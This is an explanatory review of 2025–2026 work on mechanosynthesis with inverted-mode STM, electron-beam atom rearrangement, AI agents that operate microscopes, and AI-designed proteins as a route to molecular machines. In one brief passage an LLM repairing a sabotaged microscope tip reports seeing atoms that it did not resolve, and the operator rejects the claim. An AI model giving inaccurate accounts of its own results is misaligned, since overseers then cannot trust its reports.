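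CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, got around this with inverted-mode STM, which swaps the two sides of the microscope. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced the method. Its co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

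The moving part is a silicon chip three millimetres wide with a tiny pyramid etched on it, instead of the usual sharp needle. Heating the chip to 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans and blunts the pyramid's peak, leaving a flat terrace tens of nanometres across with its atoms in regular rows. This terrace is the build site. The team reheated the chip at least a dozen times, producing a fresh terrace each time.

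The sharp points are molecules scattered over a second piece of silicon. Each has a rigid cage, made mostly of carbon, and three legs that bond to the silicon and hold the cage upright. A pair of carbon atoms sits on top, capped by an iodine atom that keeps the pair from reacting too early. A single germanium atom, at a corner of the cage that chemists call the bridgehead, connects the pair to the cage.

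As the chip sweeps over an upright molecule, current flows between the molecule and the terrace, so the molecule produces an image of the chip. One image can cover an area up to 100 nanometres across. Some molecules land the wrong way up, but they give fainter images, so the operator can skip them. To change tips, the operator only has to move the chip over another molecule, which shows the same atoms again.

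Barrera and colleagues first used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms from the chip. They took an image with one molecule, then raised the voltage from 3.2 volts to around 4, which removed the molecule's iodine and left a carbon atom with an unfilled bond. They lined this carbon up with the target hydrogen, set the voltage to zero, and moved the two 200 picometres closer together (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre). If a new scan showed no change, they repeated the approach 50 picometres deeper. In the example they describe, the hydrogen moved to the molecule at 350 picometres. They then imaged the site with a fresh molecule that still had its iodine and saw one new dangling bond where the target hydrogen had been. The procedure worked in 27 of 28 trials.

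The zero voltage is important because electrons had supplied the energy for most earlier reactions of this kind. According to the team's calculations, the hydrogen faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces are far apart. That is about 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin, so heat would almost never move the atom over it. As the molecule comes closer, the barrier falls to zero and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, which binds it more strongly, so position alone controls the reaction. Moriarty's complaint that nobody had demonstrated a mechanosynthetic step no longer holds, and neither does the sceptical view that this research had stalled.

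### Placing carbon

A tool that only removes hydrogen can't build much. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported using the same molecules to add carbon.

They started with a hydrogen-covered silicon chip at 4 kelvin. Its surface silicon atoms join in pairs, and the pairs line up in rows with troughs between them. The team used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms facing each other across a trough. They then removed the iodine from a molecule well away from the build site and centred the molecule's bare carbon pair on the gap. They set the voltage to zero and closed the distance in steps of 50 picometres, scanning after each step, until the image changed.

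Simulations suggest that the outer carbon first bonded to one of the two exposed silicon atoms, joining the two crystals through a single molecule. In the simulations, pulling the crystals apart stretched this bridge until the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium atom broke. The pair stayed on the chip, tipped over, and bonded to the other silicon atom, so it lay across the trough.

In the similar reaction that Drexler had sketched for Smalley, the tool releases its carbon because its own bond is the weaker one. Here, the calculated strengths are 5.200 electronvolts for the tool's germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond, so the tool's bond should be very slightly stronger, yet it was usually the one that broke. The calculations aren't precise enough to settle such a small difference, and the team learned which bond would break by running the reaction, much as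 the National Academies had said would be necessary.

Cowie and colleagues repeated the procedure nine times to place 18 carbon atoms in the shape of an X. Finished carbon pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks in the cold microscope. The team then brought a new molecule up to a pair already in place, forming a carbon-carbon bond and leaving a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had previously reported on silicon.

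An STM doesn't identify elements, so the team had to infer what it had made. The images match simulations of carbon bridging a trough, and each tool's image changes in a characteristic way once the tool has lost its carbon. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, who also work at CBN, used an ordinary metal tip to strip the hydrogen from small carbon molecules lying on bare silicon, and found the same trough-spanning feature. Their method used neither the tool molecules nor the inverted microscope, so the matching result makes the identification of the carbon pair fairly secure. There is less evidence for the four-carbon chain, because it has not been checked by a second method.

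The team tested each stage of a build that ends with two four-carbon chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Yield (95% confidence interval) | Chance that every step so far worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) | 91% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) | 83% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) | 70% |

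The last column multiplies the yields, which assumes that the steps are independent. Of the 351 attempts, nine removed a neighbouring hydrogen atom instead of leaving carbon, possibly because the tool molecule bent sideways. Eleven produced one-off features that the team could not explain. Only the final step repeatedly produced a misplaced product, in which either the tool or the new chain had bonded to the finished chain beside it. Crowding is likely to get worse as structures grow, so the yield may keep falling as it did at the last step, although 32 attempts are too few to measure that fall well.

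### Changing one atom in the tool

Those experiments relied heavily on hydrogen, which left only two places where carbon could bond. The company's next paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), reports pressing the same tool against bare silicon, without the hydrogen, where every surface atom is reactive. The tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent, and the pair could come to rest in three different arrangements. In many other attempts, the tool kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Because the results were so mixed, the team could plan no more than about five operations in a row.

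They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon every time. They replaced the germanium atom at the bridgehead with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach in fewer ways. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and it never left carbon behind. Because the legs changed too, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bridgehead atom, but the calculated bond strengths suggest that switching to carbon helped.

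The results at 77 kelvin are especially useful because thermal jitter there is over four times as large as at 4 kelvin and half as large as at room temperature. A perfect record at that temperature suggests that this reaction has some margin against jitter. Carbon placement has no comparable result above 4 kelvin.

With the new tool, Blue and colleagues removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to cut an L-shaped pit. In a separate pattern, one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, and they went back and removed it, a first, manual form of error correction.

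They also ran into the problem Moriarty had raised about surfaces rearranging themselves. When they used the original tool to remove one silicon atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms shifted and formed a new pair across the trough. Three such pairs appeared in another structure, apparently while the microscope was scanning it. This happened at 4 kelvin, where atoms have almost no thermal energy. Simulations could account for the final shapes, so the rearrangements don't necessarily prevent designers from building what they want, and designers could even use them. But to plan a large structure, they have to predict what the surface will do after every step.

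### What the yields allow

A 70 percent chance of finishing four steps means an average success rate of 91.6 percent per step. At that rate, an eight-step build would succeed about half the time, and a 100-step build about once in 6,500 tries.

For a build of n steps to succeed half the time, the success rate p of each step must satisfy pⁿ = ½. With 1,000 steps, p is 99.93 percent, or about one failure in 1,400 steps. If each step added two carbon atoms, the product would contain 2,000 atoms, enough for a speck of diamond a little over two nanometres wide.

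The silicon-removing tool might already have a yield of 99.93 percent, but 163 successes in a row are too few to show it. By the statistical method both papers use, that record is compatible with a true yield as low as 97.7 percent. At that yield, the tool would finish ten steps about 79 percent of the time and would almost never finish 1,000. Demonstrating 99.93 percent would take roughly 5,500 attempts without a failure.

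The carbon experiments were some fourteen orders of magnitude less accurate than Drexler and Pamlin expect stiff machinery to be. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were doing chemistry that nobody had done before, without the engineering that goes into a factory. Still, a microscope that placed one pair of atoms every second would need around 800 trillion years to place the 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms in a gram of carbon.

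Inspection eases the requirement, since the operator sees the result of each step before starting the next and may be able to repair a failure. For example, if an unwanted reaction has removed a hydrogen atom, the 2017 method could be used to replace it. But to raise an average yield of 91.6 percent to 99.93 percent, the operator would have to repair more than 99 percent of the failures, including those nobody can yet identify. The operator could also build many small pieces, throw away the bad ones and join the rest, as in convergent assembly. That requires a method for detaching and joining pieces, which these experiments did not attempt.

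The yields also cover only attempts that began with a correctly prepared site and a usable tool. Failures to find an upright molecule, remove its iodine or create the dangling bonds would lower the success rate of the whole procedure.

### Moving atoms inside a crystal

In 2026, Klein, Roccapriore and colleagues, in a team led from MIT, used an electron microscope at Oak Ridge to create over 40,000 designed defects inside a crystal at room temperature. The experiment, described in *Mesoscale atomic engineering in a crystal lattice*, took under an hour and moved more than a thousand times as many atoms as the IBM logo. The crystal was chromium sulphur bromide, a semiconductor made of stacked layers with atom-sized gaps between them.

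The team aimed a narrow beam of high-energy electrons at a column of chromium atoms, to within 20 picometres, and swung it back and forth in a chosen direction for about a second. This pushed chromium atoms into nearby gaps. Each defect consists of a displaced atom and the vacancy it left. The beam passed through the full 13 nanometres of the crystal and shifted atoms in layer after layer, so the team could make about 17 defects a second. The finished pattern is stable in air.

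Much of the advance was in aiming the beam. Imaging the crystal to find an atom exposes it to electrons that may damage it, so the team spent years developing software that could locate the beam from very little data. Earlier electron-beam experiments had worked on a much smaller scale. MIT News' *Manipulating atoms one at a time with an electron beam* describes one in which researchers made a single phosphorus atom switch positions within a layer of graphite.

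The technique is fast because the crystal's structure largely determines where each displaced atom settles. According to Questaal's *Defect engineering in a Crystal Lattice* (2026), a summary of the research, a displaced chromium atom keeps one of its bonds to sulphur and exchanges three others for bonds to bromine, so it always has a stable position to move to. Chromium atoms also move unusually easily in this material. *Defect complexes in CrSBr revealed through electron microscopy and deep learning* (2025) had already described them moving into the gaps under a beam of the same energy. Klein's team suspects that the technique will work in other crystals and is investigating some.

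Rearranging a crystal in this way differs from building an object. The beam adds no material and can move an atom only to a site that the lattice already offers. The team demonstrated ten kinds of defect. They patterned a volume containing several million atoms, of which fewer than one in a hundred moved, and the rest held the structure together throughout. The result is the same piece of crystal, with new electronic and possibly optical properties that may be useful in quantum devices. The carbon experiments are far slower, but they add atoms from outside, and each addition can support another. Enough additions could produce a shape that no existing crystal contains.

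In Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal*, Ludwig Bartels, an STM specialist at the University of California, Riverside, said the result was an order of magnitude beyond what had been possible, though he does not believe anyone will ever make computer chips this way. The result's main value for molecular manufacturing is probably in showing that software can aim at thousands of atomic sites in succession without losing track of position.

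### What a manufacturing system would still need

Speed is the most obvious gap. Each carbon placement takes several approaches, with a scan after every one, and an operator has to find a good molecule, activate it and line it up. Automation should help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge researchers have trained an AI system to manipulate individual molecules. But a faster microscope would still handle one site at a time.

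Working in parallel is harder than adding more chips. The tool molecules land on the silicon at random, so if one peak on a chip with a hundred peaks were lined up with a molecule, the other ninety-nine generally would not be. Parallel operation would need tools in a regular array, which means placing the tools with atomic precision.

Each tool also works only once. This is tolerable for small builds, because one of CBN's microscopes can reach an area of 10 by 7 micrometres, which has room for about 7,000 non-overlapping images. A factory would have to reload its tools, as the mills in *Nanosystems* are supposed to do, and neither 2026 paper demonstrates reloading.

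The range of reactions is small as well. CBN can remove hydrogen or silicon, attach a carbon pair to silicon, and attach a pair to another pair. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a cryonics publication that hopes such technology will repair frozen patients, argues that the experiments substantially support Drexler against Smalley's "fat and sticky fingers" objections. That seems right, since the tools held reactive carbon and released it where the team wanted. Smalley's later objection, that very few reactions would work, is still open. The few shown so far all took place on silicon in a near-perfect vacuum at 77 kelvin or below.

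None of the products is a three-dimensional part yet. The four-carbon chain lies across a trough with its ends bonded to silicon, and the L-shaped pit is a hole in a surface. Solid parts would need branches, rings and layers, and probably tools that deliver carbon with hydrogen attached. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that CBN is working on such carbon-hydrogen groups. The company has also designed a tool that carries one carbon atom with two hydrogens. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by a team member, calls this group nearly the smallest possible feedstock for building with carbon.

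Other laboratories could speed this up, but CBN treats the data behind the June paper as intellectual property and has applied for patents on parts of the work. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments also needs a custom microscope and a supply of molecules that take skilled chemists several steps to make.

No one has used mechanosynthesis to make a bearing, a hinge or any other moving part, let alone the tools for a next generation of machinery. CBN's chemists still make every tool by ordinary chemical synthesis, and each tool is used up after it places two carbon atoms or removes one atom.

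## AI systems that operate atomic-scale microscopes

Researchers usually place atoms manually. They look at each image, pick the settings for the next move and judge whether it worked. Several laboratories have now used AI to do parts of this work.

### Why the work is slow

Much of the delay comes from the tip, because the operator of an ordinary STM can judge its condition only from the images. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how ambiguous these images can be. Streaks may mean dirt on the surface or an unstable tip, and a pair of bumps may be two real objects or one object imaged twice by a tip with two points. To restore a bad tip, the operator pushes it into the surface or applies a voltage pulse, then takes another image. Physicists call this conditioning. Nobody can tell beforehand whether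 a push or pulse will sharpen the tip or make it worse, so conditioning can take an expert hours.

Dragging a molecule also requires choosing a voltage, a current and a speed. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bad choice may leave the molecule where it was, or change the tip so that the operator has to condition it again. The sample drifts slowly under the microscope, so a position measured in one image is slightly wrong by the next.

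### The Oak Ridge system

Narasimha's team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a system that arranges carbon monoxide molecules on a copper crystal at about 10 kelvin. Earlier, Celotta and colleagues published a paper on autonomous assembly with a scanning tunneling microscope in 2014, and Chen and colleagues used AI to move silver atoms in 2022.

The Oak Ridge system starts by scanning the surface. A neural network, trained on about 100 labelled images, finds the molecules. Another program assigns a molecule to each target site, keeping the distances short. The system then lowers the tip over one molecule, drags it towards its target and scans again to see where the molecule ended up. If it missed, the system tries again from the new position.

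The voltage, current and speed of each drag come from reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts its choices to earn higher scores. The score, or reward, for a drag that misses the target is

reward = 10 × (1 − remaining distance / starting distance)

The agent earns 5 points for moving a molecule half the distance to its target, 0 for leaving it in place, and a negative score if the molecule ends up farther away. It earns 100 if the molecule lands within a set tolerance of the target. An episode consists of up to ten attempts at one placement.

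Learning entirely by trial and error on the microscope would have taken too long, so Narasimha and colleagues first recorded drags with random settings. Few of these worked. They then added trials from a narrower range of low voltages and high currents, which experts expected to work better. They trained the agent on all the records and let it keep learning while it built. The agent came to favor low speeds and, largely in line with the experts' expectations, low voltages and high currents.

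In one comparison, the team used random settings for the first 100 attempts. These made up ten episodes, so every episode ran to its limit of ten attempts. Episodes became shorter after the agent took over. This shows that the agent did better than chance, but it doesn't show how the agent would compare with a skilled operator.

The system used simpler rules for several other problems. When a molecule got stuck, the system aimed past the target or dragged the molecule along a row of copper atoms, where it moves more easily. To correct for drift, the system treated one molecule as a fixed marker and shifted the scan area to follow it. The team had to limit this correction because a damaged tip could blur the image enough for the program to misjudge the marker's position and make the tip wander across the surface.

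The first test was a single unit cell, the smallest repeating piece of the pattern, with molecules about 1.8 nanometres apart. The team counted a molecule as placed if it was within 0.3 nanometres of its target, so it could be one copper atom off. This tolerance may be good enough for widely spaced molecules, but it is about twice the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, so a tool for bonding carbon would need to be far more accurate.

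The team then built a larger lattice of 37 molecules. Electrons at the surface of copper move almost freely in two dimensions, and carbon monoxide disturbs them wherever it sits. A triangular pattern of molecules therefore leaves the electrons a honeycomb of open spaces, arranged like the carbon atoms in graphene. As expected, the team found a dip in conductance at about 80 millivolts, which marks the Dirac point, an energy at which graphene has almost no electron states. The dip appeared across the width of the lattice, which is good evidence that the pattern worked as designed.

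People still did much of the work. The lattice required a new tip, and the agent had to be retrained for it. An operator first arranged one unit cell by hand to check the microscope's scale, which was off by about 11 percent. During the build, the molecules sometimes moved in the wrong direction, probably because the tip had changed. The operator then stopped the system and conditioned the tip before restarting. The agent's input included the positions of the molecule and target but nothing about the tip, so it could not directly detect a change in the tip.

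The laboratory's September 2026 release, which AZoNano reprinted, describes more than 25 hours of work "without a human operator", but later calls the process semi-automated and says that people sometimes have to repair the tip. The 25 hours are better understood as the time the whole lattice took, including interruptions.

The system placed 37 molecules in 25 hours, or about 1.5 an hour. It made roughly 900 attempts, about 24 for each molecule. At the reported minute or so per attempt, these took only 15 hours, and tip repairs and adjustments probably took up much of the rest. The AI system's main advantage was that nobody had to guide each move. It was not obviously faster than people working by hand, who took hours or days to make the 35-atom IBM logo.

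### Breaking chosen bonds

The carbon monoxide molecules in the Oak Ridge lattice sit on copper without bonding to each other. Other groups use AI to control chemical reactions. *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces* (Wu, Aapro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that removes bromine atoms from flat, ring-shaped molecules called porphyrins on gold. This is a useful first step toward linking molecules, which chemists often do by removing a bromine atom from each and letting them bond at the exposed places.

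The system holds the tip near a molecule and applies a voltage for eight seconds. It then takes an image, and a neural network classifies the molecule as intact, successfully broken or unrecognisable. The agent gains up to 1 point for a success and loses at least 10 for an unrecognisable result. It can try again on an intact molecule but not on a wrecked one.

With random settings, 34 percent of the molecules that changed did so in the intended way. Aiming the tip near the bond raised this to 43 percent. The agent started at the same level and reached 62 percent after its first 60 molecules. Wu and colleagues then picked one high-voltage, low-current setting from the range the agent had come to favor and used it on 49 molecules. About 80 percent reacted as intended. With so few molecules, the true rate could be from about two-thirds to nearly 90 percent. In another test, settings that had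 worked once succeeded only 42 percent of the time when repeated, apparently because the molecules lay differently on the gold and the tip had changed.

Each of these porphyrins had two bromine atoms, and removing either or both counted as success. In *Deep learning driving autonomous molecular reactions with single-bond selectivity* (2025), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at Shanghai University used a porphyrin with four bromine atoms, which their system removed in four different planned sequences. *AI-driven single-molecule lithography towards programmable molecular radical lattices* extends the approach to patterns made of many molecules with unpaired electrons.

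A team at the National University of Singapore (NUS) has used AI to make nanographenes, small flakes of carbon that can be magnetic if their shape leaves some electrons unpaired. *Intelligent synthesis of magnetic nanographenes via chemist-intuited atomic robotic probe* (2024) describes how Su, Li and colleagues combined chemists' knowledge with a neural network to choose where the microscope's tip should act on a prepared molecule. NUS's *AI-enabled atomic robotic probe to advance quantum material manufacturing* describes the reactions as autonomous and selective for particular bonds. A 2026 review, *When Organic Chemistry Meets Surface Science*, discusses a similar use of AI to make triangulenes, which are triangular nanographenes. The tip removes hydrogen so that carbon atoms in the same molecule can join into new rings. This process forms bonds as well as breaking them, but chemists put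 nearly all the carbon in place before the tip touches the molecule.

The Nanofabricator Pro, reported in August 2026, is a commercial machine from the Danish company Atlant 3D that is meant for making and testing semiconductor materials. It builds up material in very thin layers and does not choose a place for each atom, so it is further from a molecular factory than its name may suggest. The headline of an article by Dexter (2026), *Будущее уже наступило?* ("Has the future already arrived?"), on the Russian technology site iXBT, nevertheless describes a machine with which AI can assemble matter one atom at a time. Atlant 3D has yet to add the feedback loop in which AI would propose a material, measure the result and adjust the next attempt.

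### Reading the images

All the microscope systems depend on software that can recognise the result of each step. Wu and colleagues' classifiers were more than 94 percent accurate, but experts had to label thousands of images of one kind of molecule to train them. A new reaction normally requires new labels, and people still do most of the interpretation of STM images.

*Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid labelling images of each new molecule. The software uses the original molecule's structure to predict its likely products. It scatters the products over a simulated surface, draws them as simple spheres, and uses a neural network to make the pictures resemble real STM images. A second network learns to recognise the products from these pictures alone.

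On ten real images of a bromine-containing molecule heated on copper, the best version of the method scored 0.92 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. A useful version took less than an hour to train, while producing the pictures by detailed quantum calculation would have taken an estimated 200 hours or more.

The method worked only because the software narrowed down the possible products. The F1 score was above 0.8 with 15 likely products, but fell to zero when He and colleagues included all of the more than 5,000 products they could generate. Relying on a short list would be a weakness in mechanosynthesis, where the operator also needs to notice products that nobody predicted, such as the unexplained features in CBN's carbon experiments. A network trained only on expected products might misidentify such a feature.

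Another Oak Ridge group has developed AI software that finds important features in atomic force microscope images and picks the most informative areas to examine next, according to AZoM's *Transforming Atomic Force Microscopy With Autonomous AI Driven Imaging Tools* (2026).

### Repairing the tip

The system that Wu and colleagues built at Aalto University conditions its own tip by a crude rule. It pushes the tip a random distance into the gold, looks for molecules it can recognise, and pushes deeper after repeated failures. This worked well enough for removing bromine, but Narasimha and colleagues identified reliable tip conditioning as what was still missing for full autonomy.

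Cheng's team at Boston College gave the job to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their software let a model read the microscope's settings, change them, and see a new image before deciding what to do next. A human expert first taught it the usual techniques and corrected its mistakes. The team then deliberately spoiled a tungsten tip and left OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to fix it. After 71 minutes with no further help, the tip could resolve the atoms of an iron telluride crystal at 4.5 kelvin, and an expert confirmed the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 restored a different tip in 116 minutes, even though the motor that moves the tip to new areas had jammed, a fault the team had told it about in advance.

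During the second run, the model applied two identical voltage pulses. The first made the tip worse and the next sharpened it. A fixed sequence of commands would not have been enough, because the right next step depended on the result of the last one.

The models did less well with faults nobody had told them about. When the motor first jammed, the model guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue around it, so it ordered longer movements. In another run, the team secretly bent the tip. The model first reported seeing the crystal's atoms, which the operator rejected, and it never identified the fault. The human who took over could not restore that tip either. A third run failed after 222 minutes because every area the microscope could reach was dirty. The model suggested replacing the tip, but a person instead turned the sample holder by hand to expose a fresh area, and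 the model then finished in 29 minutes.

These are only a few runs on one microscope, and a tip that images well may still be bad at moving molecules. But the two unaided repairs suggest that AI could soon take over tip repair, the task that most clearly kept a person involved at Oak Ridge. Automated repair would matter less for CBN's inverted microscope, which has a ready supply of fresh tips. AI would be more useful there for finding upright molecules, lining them up and checking each reaction.

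### What one tip can do

AI can already do much of the monitoring, tuning and image reading, but the microscope remains slow. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, each image took about 42 seconds, five times as long as the voltage pulse. An agent that placed a molecule correctly on every attempt, at one attempt a minute, would work 40 times as fast as the Oak Ridge system did, but any large product would still need a great many tips working at once.

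The agents also choose settings for reactions that chemists have supplied, and they learn by failing, which a delicate structure might not survive. With a success rate of 80 percent per step, the best in the bromine experiment, an agent would complete ten steps in a row only about 11 percent of the time. None of these systems has yet built a structure by bonding one added piece of carbon to another, as CBN's operators have.

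Automation may help with testing reactions sooner than with building products. Showing that a reaction is reliable enough for 1,000-step builds takes roughly 5,500 attempts, which would be tedious for a person. At one attempt a minute, a machine with enough fresh tools and clean sites could finish them in about four days.

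## AI-designed proteins as a route to molecular machines

A microscope tip works on one site at a time, and chemists have to supply its tools. Proteins largely avoid both problems. Once a laboratory has the gene for a protein, it can put the gene into bacteria, which make the protein in bulk. A milligram of a small protein contains around 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> molecules with the same sequence, and most of them can fold on their own. The hard part is finding a gene whose protein does what an engineer wants.

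### Why protein design took so long

Drexler's 1981 plan depended on designing new proteins because natural ones, which evolved to do particular jobs in living things, make poor machine parts. A machine builder needs parts that fit together at chosen angles and hold reactive groups at chosen points, and natural proteins are unlikely to include all of them.

A protein chain can twist at two places in each amino acid. If each twist had only three possible positions, a chain of 100 amino acids could take about 10<sup>95</sup> shapes, far too many to check one by one. Comparing the shapes' energies is also difficult. Thousands of small attractions hold a folded protein together, but the chain's loss of freedom to move opposes folding almost as strongly. The folded shape is usually more stable by no more than the energy of a few weak bonds, so a small error in estimating each attraction can make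 the prediction wrong.

Drexler was right that engineers need only some sequences that fold predictably, but they still needed a way to recognise them. The biochemist David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, began with software called Rosetta that simulated how short chains of amino acids fold. *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’* (Ireland, 2026) recounts how Baker's group realised they could run the program backwards, starting from a shape and looking for a sequence that would fold into it. This worked, but early projects to design a protein that sticks to a chosen target had to screen between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that did.

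### Predicting a shape from a sequence

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold transformed the prediction half of the problem in 2020. The 2020 version takes an amino acid sequence and searches databases for related proteins from other species. It lines up their sequences and looks for positions that tend to change together. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change as a pair, because a change in only one would spoil the fit.

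A neural network then builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and revises it many times to make the entries consistent. For instance, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. Another part of the network turns the table into positions in space, and the program feeds the result back through the network for several more rounds. The output is a set of coordinates for the atoms, with a score that estimates how accurate each part is. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold's typical error along the backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

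Newer programs have extended this work. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas of protein structures generated with ESMFold2. Designers use predictors of this kind to screen new sequences before paying to make them, discarding any whose predicted shape does not match the intended one.

### Generating a new protein

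Diffusion models can generate new protein designs, whereas a predictor can only evaluate existing ones. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group introduced in 2023, learned to recover known protein structures that its developers had scrambled with random shifts and rotations. To generate a protein, the program starts with amino acids in random positions. The network predicts a clean structure from them, the program moves them part of the way toward that structure, and the process repeats dozens of times until they form a plausible backbone, the chain of atoms that runs the length of every protein.

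*Protein-protein binder design with RFdiffusion*, a tutorial from the company OpenProtein.AI, sets out the procedure for designing a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target:

1. The designer specifies the target, the patch of its surface to bind, and the length of the new protein.
2. RFdiffusion generates backbones that fit against that patch.
3. A second network, ProteinMPNN, takes each backbone and chooses amino acids that should fold into it.
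4. A structure predictor checks the sequences, and the designer sends the best ones to a laboratory.

ProteinMPNN solves the problem that Baker's group had tackled by running Rosetta backwards. In a test on natural backbones, it matched the natural amino acid at 52.4 percent of positions, compared with 32.9 percent for Rosetta. A design can work without matching the natural sequence at every position, since many sequences can fold into the same shape.

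Later models combine some of these steps. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes a single model that designs proteins and predicts structures, and NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* generates the sequence without a separate program to choose it. NVIDIA's designs included working binders for 115 of 127 targets. The company also tested designs against all the targets, not just the intended ones, and found unintended binding for every target. Such binding would be a serious fault in a machine whose parts have to self-assemble in a liquid.

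### Putting AI agents in charge of design

By 2026, AI could also do much of the work of running these programs. For *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Amir Shanehsazzadeh of Anthropic gave two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, a list of targets, a budget for rented computers and a 16,000-word guide to running a design project. With no human input on any design decision, the models read about each target, chose where to bind it, installed open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target within 24 to 48 hours.

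Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound their targets, and the models found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Of the designs the models had ranked first, 49 percent bound. One target, a protein called RBX1, had recently been the subject of an open competition, where 9 of 245 newly designed proteins bound it. Of the Claude models' 90 designs for RBX1, 28 bound it, and the best bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner.

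These agents succeeded by using specialised programs well. OpenAI tested how much a general-purpose model could design by itself. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on November 24, 2026, describes how the company's models designed proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, and reports evidence of binding across five targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the model began work on one target by proposing how the two proteins might touch, then wrote programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that contact.

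In the main experiment, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound their targets. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 18 of the 35 bound a single target, and only one bound another. GPT-6.2 supplied the three-dimensional shapes, but a relative of ProteinMPNN chose the amino acids, and two specialised predictors picked which designs to test. The 10.9 percent is therefore the success rate of general and specialised AI used together. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19 percent, but on different targets, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

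Another OpenAI result bears more directly on molecular machines. The MotifBench test involves designing a protein that holds a given cluster of atoms in a fixed arrangement, as a tool for guiding a reaction would have to do. OpenAI's latest internal model met the test's requirements for both the cluster and the overall shape in 43.7 percent of attempts, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The scores come from computer predictions, and no laboratory has yet checked the designs. OpenAI's models were still poor at ordinary structure prediction, where the best of them scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

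Binding is useful in machine parts because parts that bind each other can assemble themselves. But a protein can pass a binding test while sitting at a slightly wrong angle on its target. Shanehsazzadeh's team did not measure the structure of any design, so exactly how each one binds its target is still a prediction. That uncertainty would be too large for a machine that positions molecules to within a tenth of a nanometre.

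Several joints would also have to work in the same device. If each had a 27 percent chance of working, a device with five new joints would work about once in 700 tries. Engineers would do better to test the joints separately, because with ten independent designs for one joint, the chance that at least one works is about 96 percent. This approach works only if the joints behave the same way once they are combined, which is why unintended binding matters so much.

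### Rigid frameworks

A molecular machine needs a frame to hold its parts in fixed positions, and protein designers can already make large ones. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Dowling and colleagues described self-assembling cages made of 240, 540 and 960 protein molecules, the largest of them 96 nanometres across.

They can do so because they are highly repetitive. Each kind of protein appears in many equivalent places, so a part designed to attach at one would attach at all of them. A machine needs places that differ, and DNA is better at providing them because two strands stick together only if their sequences match. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, hundreds of short strands fold one long strand into a planned shape. Each short strand has its own sequence and therefore its own place, so a designer can use it as an address for attaching something else. The addresses on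 Rothemund's first shapes were about six nanometres apart, which is precise enough for arranging proteins but not for choosing between neighbouring atoms.

Frameworks have been made from both DNA and protein. An obvious next step is to combine the two, using DNA for the layout and designed proteins for the finer work.

### Controlled motion

Proteins that move are harder to design than proteins that stay still, because the sequence has to suit at least two shapes and the path between them. In 2023, Praetorius and colleagues designed protein hinges that switch from one shape to another when a particular molecule binds. Interest in using such parts in medicine seems to be growing. UCSF Magazine, for example, published an article titled *Our Future Medicines Will Toggle, Hinge, and Slide*.

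Motors are less advanced. In 2022 Courbet and colleagues, working with Baker, designed a protein axle that sits inside a protein ring. Images showed the axle at several angles, as the team had planned. But the axle had no source of power, and random thermal motion turned it in either direction. A motor has to use energy to favour one direction, as natural protein motors do.

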